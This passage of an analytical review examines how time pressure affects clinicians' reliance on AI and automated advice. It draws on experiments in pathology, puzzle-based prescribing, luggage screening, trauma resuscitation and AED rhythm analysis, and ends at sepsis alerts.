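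The task was also unusual in that everything the expert needed was in the image, so she could form her own opinion within the time limit, even if it was a slightly worse one. A doctor who has ten seconds to check a drug recommendation can't open the old notes, ask about allergies and find out why the program chose that drug, so the deadline may keep her from checking it at all. Because the experts in the experiment could still do most of the checking, the results may well underestimate the effect of a time limit on those who can't.

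Doctors might rely on the AI more or less when treating real patients. Rosbach and colleagues suspect that participants in an online study, who had no clinical background information and no other views of the tissue, may have taken less care than they do at work. More care might mean less reliance on the AI. But a doctor who fears blame for ignoring a warning might follow it more readily than a volunteer who faces no consequences. The examples of cells shown with each prediction may also have increased participants' trust in the model.

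Participants always used the AI in the second round, so practice in the first could have made the AI look more helpful than it was, although the two-week gap should have limited this. The fixed order can't easily explain the differences between hurried and unhurried estimates, because the team randomly assigned which time condition and which set of images each participant saw first. The small sample of 28 participants affects all the results. They all came from an existing professional network, and the AI gave each of them the same predictions on the same 20 patches, so a few difficult images could have had a large influence.

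Doctors closer to treatment decisions give advice different weights. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, physicians deciding quickly who should be admitted to intensive care moved 34% of the way towards the software's advice, and their median trust in it was only 4 out of 10. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians estimating whether cancer patients would soon die gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.44 and another clinician's advice a weight of 0.31. These tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a deadline, but the results make it risky to assume that the weight of 0.54 from the tumour-cell task would also apply in an emergency department.

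How much the results matter for treatment also depends on the kind of decision. A doctor choosing a dose or a volume of fluid can move part of the way towards the software's figure, as the pathologists did, and moving further towards a wrong figure could do more harm. Other decisions, such as whether to give a defibrillator shock or transfer a patient to another hospital, are all-or-nothing. For these, the number of wrong decisions matters more than the distance from the right answer. The experiment found no increase in wrong decisions, but it was also least able to detect an increase there.

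## Time-pressure experiments in other tasks

Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave up correct estimates for wrong ones no more often with a ten-second deadline than without it. Other researchers have tested time pressure in logic puzzles, luggage screening, exam predictions and missile planning. In some of these experiments people relied more on automated advice when they were short of time, and in others they didn't.

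### Two opposite effects of a deadline

A deadline could increase reliance on a recommendation through anchoring, in which a person starts from the first answer she sees and adjusts it until it seems plausible. Adjusting takes time, so a hurried person stops closer to the first answer. If a doctor has thirty seconds and sees "ciprofloxacin" before she has thought of a drug herself, she will probably prescribe it.

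But using advice takes time too. A doctor who has already chosen a drug has to read the recommendation, notice that it differs and work out which choice is better. If she runs out of time, it is easiest to keep her own answer. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had before their first answer from the time they had for their final one. People followed the AI more often when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of the time before the first answer varied with the task.

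According to this account, a hurried person falls back on whichever answer came first, so it should matter a good deal whether she sees the advice before or after forming her own view.

### Prescribing for aliens

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested both orders. Members of the public chose a medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. Under one rule, an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure might need tranquillisers, and the participant would have to infer the low blood pressure from another rule about brain fog. Two medicines were acceptable for each alien. The better one scored 1, the other 0.5, and anything else 0.

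The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was 0.70. It also gave a short reason. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant adopted.

Some participants saw the advice together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and a format without advice, and a fourth group never got advice. Hurried participants saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, and had 20 seconds to reconsider if the advice came after their first answer. When the time ran out, the digits turned red, but participants could still answer.

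In the main experiment, 316 adults in the United States worked for twenty minutes, either with the timers or without them.

| Group | Average score, no timer → timer | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

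Over-reliance rose significantly among people who saw the advice first (p = 0.008). Without timers, the three groups with advice did about equally well on every measure. With timers, the advice-first group was the fastest and the most over-reliant, but about as accurate as the other two.

An 18-point rise in over-reliance did little damage because it applied only to the 40% of puzzles in which the AI didn't recommend the best medicine, and so affected about 7% of all puzzles. In the other 60%, following the AI was quick and correct. Hurried people without advice scored only 0.51, far below the AI's 0.70, so relying on it more was a reasonable response to the timer. With a worse AI, the same habit would have done much more damage.

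Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice first better balances speed and accuracy under time pressure. At 41 seconds per alien, a participant could treat about 29 in twenty minutes, compared with 22 at 55 seconds.

Their earlier experiment, with 159 people, gave a less clear result. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and over-reliance on advice shown first rose only from 51% to 56% (p = 0.13). People who had worked under a timer kept nearly the same pace once it was gone, which made the two conditions more alike. The pathologists also worked both with and without a deadline, so a similar carry-over in pace may have hidden part of the effect in their study.

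Over-reliance was also a fairly stable trait, and people who over-relied in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. Personality questionnaires predicted it only weakly. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants into two equal groups, over-reliers and everyone else. Under time pressure, over-reliers with AI advice did better than people without it, but no better than the AI would have done alone. The other group, when given advice, did better than both people without advice and the AI alone.

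This comparison is partly circular, because anyone who rejects more bad advice will usually score higher. The team therefore repeated it, classifying people by their first ten minutes and scoring them on their last ten, and the pattern largely held. They also report that over-reliers answered faster, but the correlation they give for hurried participants (−0.04) is far too small to be significant among 138 people, so that figure is probably wrong.

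### Earlier experiments that disagree

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that people anchored more strongly on an AI's prediction under short deadlines. The researchers asked 47 online workers to predict whether a student would pass a class, showing them the AI's prediction alongside ten facts such as absences and weekly hours of study. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and couldn't move on early.

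The team trained participants on 15 examples, then gave them 36 cases, including eight in which it had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The extra time therefore seems to have helped them recognise bad advice, not just made them disagree more. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the 95% interval for the effect of the extra 15 seconds runs from about 2 to 27 percentage points. Participants also had reason to trust the AI too much, because the team had told them it was 85% accurate, but only 58% of its predictions in the test were right.

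Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Hurried participants depended on the aid more. This improved results when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure worsened results when the aid was unreliable. Rice's group had already linked dependence to better performance in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). The 2009 paper suggests that time pressure could stop people from ignoring a good aid, though a hospital would have to be very sure its software was reliable before trying this.

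Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such gain. In two laboratory experiments, participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. They worked without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a poor one. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter deadline hurt performance with or without an aid. When it came afterwards, the shorter deadline hurt only those without an aid. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. If the shorter deadline had made people defer more to the reliable aid, their performance should have moved closer to the aid's, but it didn't. This counts against a large rise in reliance, but it doesn't show that reliance fell.

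In a follow-up, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices 5 or 10 seconds per image and an aid that was right 85% of the time. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, and there was no sign that hurried people relied more on the aid. Most of the additional errors were missed weapons, though some of these may only reflect the experiment's rule that running out of time counted as answering "no weapon".

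In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied missile planning. The team included Cummings, whose 2004 paper the FDA cites on automation bias. They analysed results from 16 people, mostly MIT students, who had five minutes to assign missiles to missions. Participants could plan by hand or use an automated planner, whose solutions were valid but usually not the best available. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

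The odds of calling the planner doubled in the hurried version (95% interval 1.2 to 3.4), while the order in which people browsed, compared and matched missiles didn't change significantly. But the hurried version also involved a second plan, which would have given participants a reason to call the planner again even with another five minutes.

Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner once the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. The best performer in the hurried version let the planner produce a solution, which left him time to improve it by changing one pair of missiles.

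### Whether the tasks explain the disagreement

Rieger and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Rice's because his group used much tighter deadlines, while their own task was fairly easy and their aid only moderately reliable. Their novices were right 88% of the time without help, slightly more often than the aid, so following it more closely would have lowered their accuracy. In the alien task, hurried people had much more to gain from the AI. The participants who predicted exam results had at least heard that their AI was very accurate. People under time pressure may rely more on advice mainly when they think it is better than their own hurried judgment.

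The order of the advice also explains part of the disagreement. In the alien-prescribing task, over-reliance rose by 18 points when the advice came first and by only 8 when it came second. Order doesn't explain the luggage results, though. The 2021 aid showed a red or green signal before the image appeared, and the signal took almost no time to read, yet hurried participants showed no extra dependence on it.

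The researchers also measured different things. Swaroop's and Rastogi's teams counted how often people accepted bad advice, Boussemart's counted requests for help, and Rieger and Manzey compared overall performance. A hurried screener could follow the aid more often and still perform worse, because she would have searched less of the image herself.

These differences probably explain much of the split, but not all of it. Rieger and Manzey varied the deadline, the reliability of the aid and the order of the advice within one task, and time pressure never improved performance, even with a reliable aid. The FDA's statement that automation bias increases with urgency seems true of some tasks but too general as a rule. It is most likely to hold when a doctor sees short, confident advice before forming an opinion. A long report that she has to open separately may influence her less when she is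 in a hurry.

### Adapting the assistance to the person and the time

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* describes a test of whether a clearer explanation makes up for a shorter deadline. People had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which drone to send on a mission. They made worse use of the advice when they had less time. More transparent advice led to better decisions overall, but it didn't remove the harm from the shorter deadline.

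Swaroop and colleagues propose adjusting the timing of advice to the user and the difficulty of the problem. Their evidence comes from the group that received a mixture of formats under the timer. On hard puzzles, over-reliers scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to their accuracy, and seeing the advice first was faster. The other participants did equally well on hard puzzles in either order and saved time by seeing the advice first.

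Software could therefore learn from a person's past decisions how she uses advice. If she relies on it too much, the software could make her answer before seeing it, but only when a case is hard. It might judge difficulty from the AI's uncertainty. The proposal is plausible, but Swaroop and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and each comparison probably involves only about twenty people.

Doctors who over-rely on AI would also be harder to identify in a hospital. The AI in the alien task gave imperfect advice 40% of the time, so researchers could learn a good deal about each participant from twenty minutes of puzzles. If a medical program is wrong for 10% of patients, a doctor sees only ten errors in a hundred recommendations, and those errors may never be discovered.

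Having a clinician answer before seeing the advice also takes time that some patients don't have. In the mixed group, hurried participants took 43 seconds per puzzle when they saw the advice first and 66 seconds when they answered first. An extra 23 seconds is trivial when issuing a repeat prescription but not when treating a patient who has stopped breathing.

Adaptive software could cause another problem by showing advice less often. Swaroop and colleagues found that, without a timer, people over-relied significantly more on advice shown first when they received it only some of the time than when they always received it. They did not find this effect under time pressure, perhaps because over-reliance was already high.

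Rastogi and colleagues instead adapted the time to the AI's confidence. They reasoned that a team with a fixed amount of time should spend most of it on cases where the AI's confidence is low, because a person is more likely to improve on the AI there. They tested this with 479 people and the same exam task, but withheld three of the ten facts from the AI so that participants had information it lacked. Each participant who had the AI's help judged 40 students in about 700 seconds. Under the adaptive scheme, participants had 25 seconds for each of the 20 cases in which the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for each of the other 20. Others had 17.5 seconds for every case.

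Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 61.5% with equal times, 61.0% with adapted times, and 61.9% when participants also saw a label that gave the AI's confidence as low or high. Combining the label with adapted times did help when the AI was both unsure and wrong. Participants then got 43.8% of cases right, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI. People without AI, who had 25 seconds for every case, got 61.8% of these same cases right, so the combination offset only part of the harm from the wrong advice.

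Without the label, adapting the time may have backfired. Participants agreed with the AI less often in cases where it was confident, and Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long pauses in other cases made the AI seem worse than it was.

Such a scheme also leaves people the least time to check the AI's most confident mistakes. More time might not have helped much in this experiment, since people without AI got only 30% of those cases right. A ten-second limit might do more harm when a doctor could otherwise find the answer in an old note.

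### What haste does to the person who checks

Whether a check works also depends on how well the clinician can judge the case herself. In *The PERFORM Study*, Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues (2025) gave 60 multiple-choice cases to 24 obstetrics and gynaecology residents at the University of Messina. The residents got 73.2% right in the 40 cases without a time limit and 49.6% in the 20 with one. Eight language models from 2024 or earlier answered the same questions, and their accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5% (p = 0.075).

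A countdown shouldn't affect a language model's accuracy, so the models' decline suggests that the timed questions were harder, though it could also be chance. The residents' loss is still large after adjusting for difficulty. Martinelli and colleagues' adjustment raises the residents' timed accuracy to 56.5%, which leaves a loss of about 17 points, and using the models' decline to measure difficulty instead leaves a loss of about 14.

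No resident saw a model's answer, so the results don't show whether hurried doctors rely more on AI. The paper's figure of a 29.7% improvement in first-year residents' performance with AI is a projection. The breakdown by experience also needs some caution, because the accuracy figures for the five years of training average about 55%, while the residents' overall accuracy was 65%.

The results suggest how useful a hurried second opinion is. Suppose a program gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and a resident works out her own answer each time. For simplicity, assume that her errors are unrelated to the program's and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

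| | No time limit | Time limit, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's own accuracy | 73.2% | 56.5% |
| Wrong recommendations she disagrees with | 73 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| Correct recommendations she disagrees with | 241 of 900 | 392 of 900 |
| Share of her disagreements in which the program is wrong | 23% | 13% |

Under the time limit, she is right in only about one disagreement in eight. She would do better on average to follow the program whenever they differ, but then her check would protect nobody. The real numbers could be worse. The residents and the three best models tended to fail on the same questions (r = 0.67), so she will often be wrong when the program is.

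However, a doctor can often spot a bad recommendation without knowing the right answer. For example, she can reject penicillin just by noticing that the patient is allergic to it. The table is therefore more realistic for a difficult diagnosis than for a simple prescription check.

Practice can make a quick check more accurate. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew flew low over the ground in a simulator and had ten seconds to judge whether a drone had described a target's position correctly. Half of the descriptions were wrong, and the aircrew misjudged about half of the full set, which is no better than guessing.

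Eighteen of them then spent 45 minutes on 160 practice judgments, with feedback after each. The next day their error rate was 25%, compared with 43% among those who hadn't practised, and their average response time had fallen from 7.5 to 6.0 seconds. Nobody did the task without a deadline, so the experiment can't show how many of the original errors came from haste and how many from having to fly at the same time. A hospital could train doctors similarly, using simulated cases from the program they will rely on in an emergency, although the trained aircrew still misjudged one description in four.

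## Immediate treatment: defibrillation and trauma resuscitation

Practice can speed up a check, but some patients need treatment before anyone could finish checking. In a cardiac arrest, a bystander may rely on an automated external defibrillator (AED), a portable device that reads the heart's rhythm and advises or gives an electric shock. Most bystanders couldn't check that advice even if they had an hour. In trauma resuscitation, the emergency treatment of a badly injured patient, an experienced team could question a program's advice but may have only a minute or two.

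### How a defibrillator decides

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver and pump no blood. A shock can stop the quivering and let a normal rhythm return. It doesn't help a heart with no electrical activity (asystole), and it can disrupt one that is beating normally.

An AED picks up the heart's electrical signal through two pads on the chest. Its software measures features such as the rate, duration and height of the waves, and compares them with cut-offs the manufacturer chose. Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar (2010), in *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs*, treat this as a choice between shock and no shock. The rhythms that need a shock are fibrillation with large waves and rapid ventricular tachycardia, in which the lower chambers beat dangerously fast. Other rhythms call for no shock, apart from a few intermediate ones such as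 fibrillation with very small waves.

An automated external defibrillator (AED) can read the heart rhythm in as little as five seconds, as does the French device that Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024) evaluated in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*. A fully automated AED then gives the shock itself, while a semi-automated one prompts the user to give it, according to an FDA order in the Federal Register (2015).

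A lower limit on wave height catches more weak ventricular fibrillation, but it also mistakes more harmless signals for fibrillation. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man in cardiac arrest whose AED had a limit of 0.08 millivolts, lower than in other devices. The software mistook small waves from the upper chambers of his heart for ventricular fibrillation, and he received a shock as a result. Most AEDs have a single setting, so a user can't adjust the limit to suit the patient.

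### What a bystander can check

Reading a heart trace takes training, and even specialists with no deadline sometimes disagree. Three emergency physicians labelled the recordings for Didon and colleagues, who excluded some because the physicians couldn't reach a consensus. A bystander has no training, often has no trace to look at, and has only a few seconds to decide. One commenter on the FDA's order pointed out that lay users often rely on the AED completely.

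A bystander can still judge whether the person needs an AED at all, because seeing that someone is unresponsive and not breathing normally requires no knowledge of heart traces. The accuracy of the device's advice depends heavily on that judgment. Krauthamer and colleagues give the example of a device that detects 90% of shockable rhythms and correctly withholds a shock in 99% of the others. In one hospital study, 23% of adults with apparent cardiac arrest had a shockable rhythm. In that group, 96.4% of the device's advice to shock would be right. If people attached the same device to anybody who had fainted, and only 1% of them had a shockable rhythm, just 48% of its advice to shock would be right.

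The user also decides whether to carry out the advice. Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017) reviewed 1,114 AED recordings in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*. The devices advised a shock 1,091 times, but patients did not receive 59 of those shocks. The operator failed to deliver the shock 33 times, somebody removed the AED 17 times, and the operator switched it off 8 times. The remaining case had another cause.

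### Accuracy goals and field results

The American Heart Association set accuracy goals for AEDs in 1997, one for each type of rhythm. The goal for a normal rhythm is the strictest because a needless shock could disrupt it, as Krauthamer and colleagues explain. Three experts should agree on what each test recording shows, and the recordings should be free of interference. Researchers still use these goals to test new software, as in *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*.

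The table lists the goals alongside two field studies. Didon and colleagues studied 285 patients over age 12 in the Paris area, and *Automated external defibrillator* reports on cardiac arrests in children.

| Rhythm | Correct advice | Goal | Paris | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation, larger waves | Shock | over 90% | 657 of 692 (94.9%) | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | Shock | over 75% | too few cases | 2 of 6 (33%) |
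| Normal rhythm | No shock | over 99% | 16 of 16 | 114 of 114 |
| Asystole | No shock | over 95% | 617 of 619 (99.7%) | 985 of 985 |
| Other rhythms | No shock | over 95% | 1,077 of 1,085 (99.3%) | 413 of 416 (99%) |

The Paris figure for fibrillation is probably too high. The study included only patients for whom the AED advised a shock at the first reading, so it left out anyone whose fibrillation the device missed at the start. In later readings that began during chest compressions, the device detected 91.4% of fibrillation, just above the goal. Two authors work for the manufacturer, and one of them holds the patents on the algorithm. In children, the device missed four of the six cases of rapid tachycardia, but six cases are too few to judge it by.

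Zijlstra and colleagues looked at AED use more broadly and found similar accuracy. The devices detected 99% of fibrillation with larger waves and advised no shock for 98% of the rhythms that didn't need one. Still, 44 of the 1,091 recommendations to shock were wrong. The team attributed 28 of these errors to the operator and 15 to the device, and couldn't classify one. Only two of the resulting shocks changed the patient's rhythm.

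*Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) reports a sensitivity of only 81%, but that figure is the share of needed shocks that patients received, so it includes operator errors. Of 130 missed shocks in Boston, operators caused 70 and devices caused 55. Counting only device errors gives a sensitivity of about 92%.

Fully automatic AEDs, which give the shock themselves, would clearly have prevented only 33 of the 129 errors that Zijlstra and colleagues counted, although they suggest that such devices may prevent most errors. In those 33 cases, the operator failed to deliver the shock. They made up a little over half of the undelivered shocks but only a quarter of all the errors. Full automation also removes the user's chance to hold back a shock when somebody is still touching the patient.

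### Testing in place of review

Specialists check an AED's software before the emergency. They label thousands of recordings without time pressure, and the developer measures how often the software's output matches their labels. The bystander relies on that measured accuracy instead of reading the trace herself.

This works because the task is narrow. The software always chooses between the same two recommendations, to shock or not to shock, using the same kind of signal. Experts can usually establish afterwards which one was right. The device also stores each recording, so they can keep measuring its accuracy after it goes on sale. A program that recommended drugs as well as shocks would need separate tests for each drug and each kind of patient.

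The Paris device also includes a quick second check. After the first advice to shock, rescuers do chest compressions. About a minute later, the software reads the rhythm from 16 seconds of signal, even though the compressions distort it. If it detects a shockable rhythm, rescuers pause compressions for a clean five-second reading before giving a shock. The reading during compressions wrongly indicated a shock in 117 of 1,465 cases. The clean reading corrected 114 of those errors and wrongly cancelled 6 of the 380 correct detections.

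Unnecessary pauses in compressions lasted a median of ten seconds. But the median time between fibrillation returning and the next shock fell from 117 seconds to 53, because rescuers no longer had to wait two minutes between readings. The software can therefore make a check that a human couldn't complete in time, although both readings come from the same manufacturer's software and could share a weakness.

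Doctors can also make some decisions in advance. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* describes hospital devices that monitor patients at risk and can shock them without anybody pressing a button. Doctors can program such a device for each patient, deciding when and how it will react. This gives them time to reflect on the settings, but only for patients they already know are at risk.

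Testing before sale offers less protection to unusual patients. *A fatal combination of situs inversus, pregnancy and cardiac arrest* (Calle, De Leeuw and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which an AED gave several wrongful shocks, probably because the software misclassified a fast rhythm with very small waves as fibrillation. A device can meet every performance goal on average and still fail repeatedly in one person, since the same feature of that person's heart signal may cause the same error each time.

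A defibrillator with an accurate algorithm can still fail to deliver a shock, for example because its battery is dead. *Analysis of automated external defibrillator device failures* covers reports to the FDA about patients who died, including 1,150 failed attempts at defibrillation between 1993 and 2008. In 524 of them, the device failed to deliver a shock it had recommended, and in 149, the operator disagreed with its reading of the rhythm. These reports don't show how common failures were, because nobody knows how often people used AEDs in that period.

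ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016) reports that the FDA received about 72,000 reports of problems with AEDs between 2005 and September 2014, and that manufacturers began more than 100 recalls in that period. In 2015 the FDA therefore moved AEDs to its most demanding route to market, which includes a review of how the company makes the device. One commenter had asked for a lighter route for devices used by professionals, who can recognise a malfunction and fall back on their own experience. The FDA refused, saying it lacked enough information to assure safety under lighter rules, whatever the user's training.

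Human review is still useful after the emergency, when a cardiologist has time to read the AED's recording properly. *Resuscitation with an AED* reports that in 11–13% of cardiac arrests outside hospital, the shockable rhythm appears only in that recording. A cardiologist who never sees it may not realise that the patient had a cardiac arrest, and may fail to offer an implanted defibrillator. A shock also doesn't prove that there was fibrillation, since the device may have been wrong.

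The evidence that AEDs read rhythms accurately is stronger than the evidence on how much bystanders' use of them improves survival. According to *Bystander automated external defibrillator beneficial in OHCA*, a systematic review linked bystander use with better outcomes but rated the evidence as low to very low quality.

### Designing a display for trauma teams

A trauma team has to combine many kinds of information, not just a heart trace. The leader usually stands at the foot of the bed and listens to reports from the ambulance crew and from the doctor examining the patient. *Decision support by machine learning systems for acute management* lists time pressure, reliance on memory and multitasking among the causes of errors, and cites a finding that even established trauma centres followed their protocols only 53% of the time.

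In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a display to help teams treating injured children with two decisions: whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery. They first ran a survey at Children's National Hospital in Washington, which treats about 600 injured children a year in its resuscitation rooms. Of the 19 physicians who replied, 17 wanted the software to recommend interventions, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would receive one, and 15 wanted to see the patient information it had used.

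Only three wanted to know how well the software performed, and only three wanted to know how developers had built it, though a doctor could learn both before her shift.

The researchers then interviewed nine emergency physicians, had them sketch a display, and revised their own drafts in response. The physicians wanted a clean layout that highlighted abnormal findings and showed how vital signs were changing. They disagreed more about the advice than about the information. One said a "medium risk" label would leave him unsure whether the software was recommending the treatment. Others wanted to be free to ignore a recommendation but worried about the legal consequences of doing so, especially if the hospital kept it on record.

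The finished design had two versions. Both showed the patient's information as it came in, marked abnormal findings, and used colour to show changes in vital signs. One also gave a risk level and a recommendation for each of the two treatments.

### Twelve cases and two minutes each

Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems took part in the experiment. Twenty worked in surgery (most of them still in training), ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. All had completed a standard course in trauma care. The researchers discarded one critical care doctor's decisions because of technical problems.

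Each participant worked through 12 cases from real resuscitations, which the researchers chose because the need for blood or brain surgery was uncertain. A recorded voice described the patient for about 90 seconds while a monitor showed vital signs. The participant could answer at any time until 30 seconds after the recording ended. Three cases came with no AI support, three with the information display, and six with information and recommendations.

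The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. Each participant was due to receive 12 recommendations, nine right and three wrong. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often. The recommendations appeared only when the recording ended, because the software was supposed to wait for all the information.

| Support | Correct, if final answer came during the recording | Correct, if it came afterwards | Odds of a correct decision, compared with no AI |
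|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% | |
| Information | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (95% interval 0.79–1.98) |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (95% interval 1.21–2.70) |

Across 816 decisions, participants did significantly better with information and recommendations together than with no AI (p = 0.01). Information alone made no significant difference (p = 0.33). But the two kinds of support didn't differ significantly (p = 0.15), so the experiment doesn't show that adding recommendations is better than information alone.

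Participants without AI did only slightly better than chance (50%) on these yes-or-no questions. With recommendations, they were right at most 68% of the time. They would have scored better by following every recommendation, since the simulated AI was right 75% of the time. The same was true in several of the earlier experiments on time pressure. However, the researchers set the 75% accuracy themselves, so it doesn't show how well real software would do.

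It is also hard to credit the recommendations with the whole improvement, because most participants settled on an answer before they saw them. In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, participants moved on before it appeared. After seeing it, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15.

Answers that participants settled on during the recording were also more accurate when a recommendation was due to follow (64%) than when it wasn't (55%), even though the two displays were identical until the recording ended. The first group excludes people who later corrected themselves, but that explains only about two or three percentage points of the gap. Chance may account for much of the rest, or participants may have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation.

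The effect of wrong recommendations is uncertain for the same reason. Participants who saw a correct recommendation gave the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw a wrong one. But all the wrong recommendations concerned borderline decisions, which were harder anyway. Once the researchers accounted for difficulty, they found no significant effect (p = 0.47).

Neither kind of support changed how long participants took to reach a first or final answer. The recommendations came at the end, so the experiment had little chance of showing that they saved time. In about half of all decisions, participants chose an initial answer after hearing only the ambulance report and the first vital signs, before any examination findings. They ran out of time in only eight decisions. The time limit therefore seems to have mattered less than the habit of deciding early.

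### Whether to recommend at all

The case for recommendations is that a clear instruction is quicker to use than a list of findings. In the experiment with sick aliens, showing the advice first saved time for people in a hurry. A recommendation can also challenge a doctor who has made up her mind too soon. A list of findings may not, because she can search it for evidence that she was right.

Supporters of information without recommendations want the team to do the reasoning. The software organises the facts, and the doctors use them to test their own ideas. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred this approach to risk scores that could challenge their authority. They also cite an experiment on nutrition decisions in which people learned more from an AI's explanations when it didn't recommend a choice.

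Participants in the trauma experiment were similarly divided. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations. One emergency physician valued even wrong advice because "it forces me to stop and think". Twelve ignored the recommendations, some because they thought the advice lacked nuance and others because they didn't know how developers had trained the system. A senior surgeon found it "discomfiting" to receive advice that differed from his own decision. A surgical resident said she might be afraid to go against the AI during a real emergency, even without knowing how accurate it was.

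A team could include all of these people. If the leader ignores a recommendation that a colleague trusts, the two may spend the next minute arguing about it. Some participants raised this concern, but the experiment tested clinicians one at a time, so it can't show how often this would happen.

Information shown without a recommendation can also sway a doctor, though participants worried about this less. Any display has to emphasise some findings over others. The experiment's display also left out anything the team hadn't yet measured, so a doctor could see four normal readings and not notice that a fifth was missing. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest showing which measurements are missing.

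The timing of a recommendation may matter as much as whether to give one. Early advice could stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment, but the software would have little information to go on. Waiting would make the advice more accurate, but the team would often have already decided by the time it arrived. The researchers propose a third kind of support, in which the software estimates how long a brain scan will take, how likely the scan is to change the recommendation, and how the patient may change in the meantime. These estimates would help the team decide whether to wait, and would leave the choice of treatment to them.

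### Why trauma advice is harder to test in advance

Testing software as thoroughly as an AED would help when a trauma team has too little time to check its advice, but trauma resuscitation is such a broad task that this is difficult. *Exploring Runtime Decision Support for Trauma Resuscitation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that predicts what a team will do in the next minute, choosing among 61 types of activity. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed activities and false predictions, was 0.67 out of 1. Even a high score would not show that the program's advice was good, because the score measures how well it predicts what teams do, and teams make mistakes.

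The right answer is also harder to establish. Two physicians reviewed 28 uncertain cases for Mastrianni and colleagues, with the full records and no deadline, and disagreed in four of them about whether the patient needed blood. For brain surgery, the researchers counted whatever had happened to the patient as correct.

Those 28 cases came from five years of records at a busy hospital. To be 95% confident that a program is wrong in fewer than 5% of such cases, a developer would have to test it on about 60 cases without an error. This hospital would need more than ten years to collect that many. By contrast, Zijlstra and colleagues had 3,310 AED readings from three years. Hospitals could pool their trauma cases, but they would have to record the same details and agree on what counts as the right decision. *Science fiction or clinical reality*, a review of AI in trauma care, also calls for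 prospective evaluation, which means testing on new patients instead of old records.

A trauma team has the advantage that it can often begin a treatment before committing to it. A nurse can fetch blood while the leader questions the recommendation, and the team can stop a transfusion partway through if the next findings count against it. Brain surgery can't be undone, but staff can prepare the operating room during a scan. A shock is over in an instant, but if an AED wrongly withholds one, the next reading comes within about two minutes, and few of the wrongly advised shocks in the Dutch recordings changed the heart's rhythm.

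The harm from waiting also differs. During fibrillation no blood circulates without compressions, so even a ten-second pause in them to study the trace does some harm. An injured child may be able to wait two minutes for a second blood pressure reading, or may be bleeding too fast to wait. An AED can follow the same schedule for everyone in cardiac arrest, but a trauma team has to judge how long each patient can wait, often before knowing what is wrong.

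## Urgent treatment: sepsis alerts

In sepsis, an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. The guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026) estimates about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, drugs that raise it (vasopressors). Most patients need treatment within hours, so a doctor usually has longer to check a sepsis alert than a trauma team has to check its software. But sepsis is hard to recognise early, because a fever and a fast pulse can also come from pneumonia, a blood clot or a recent operation.

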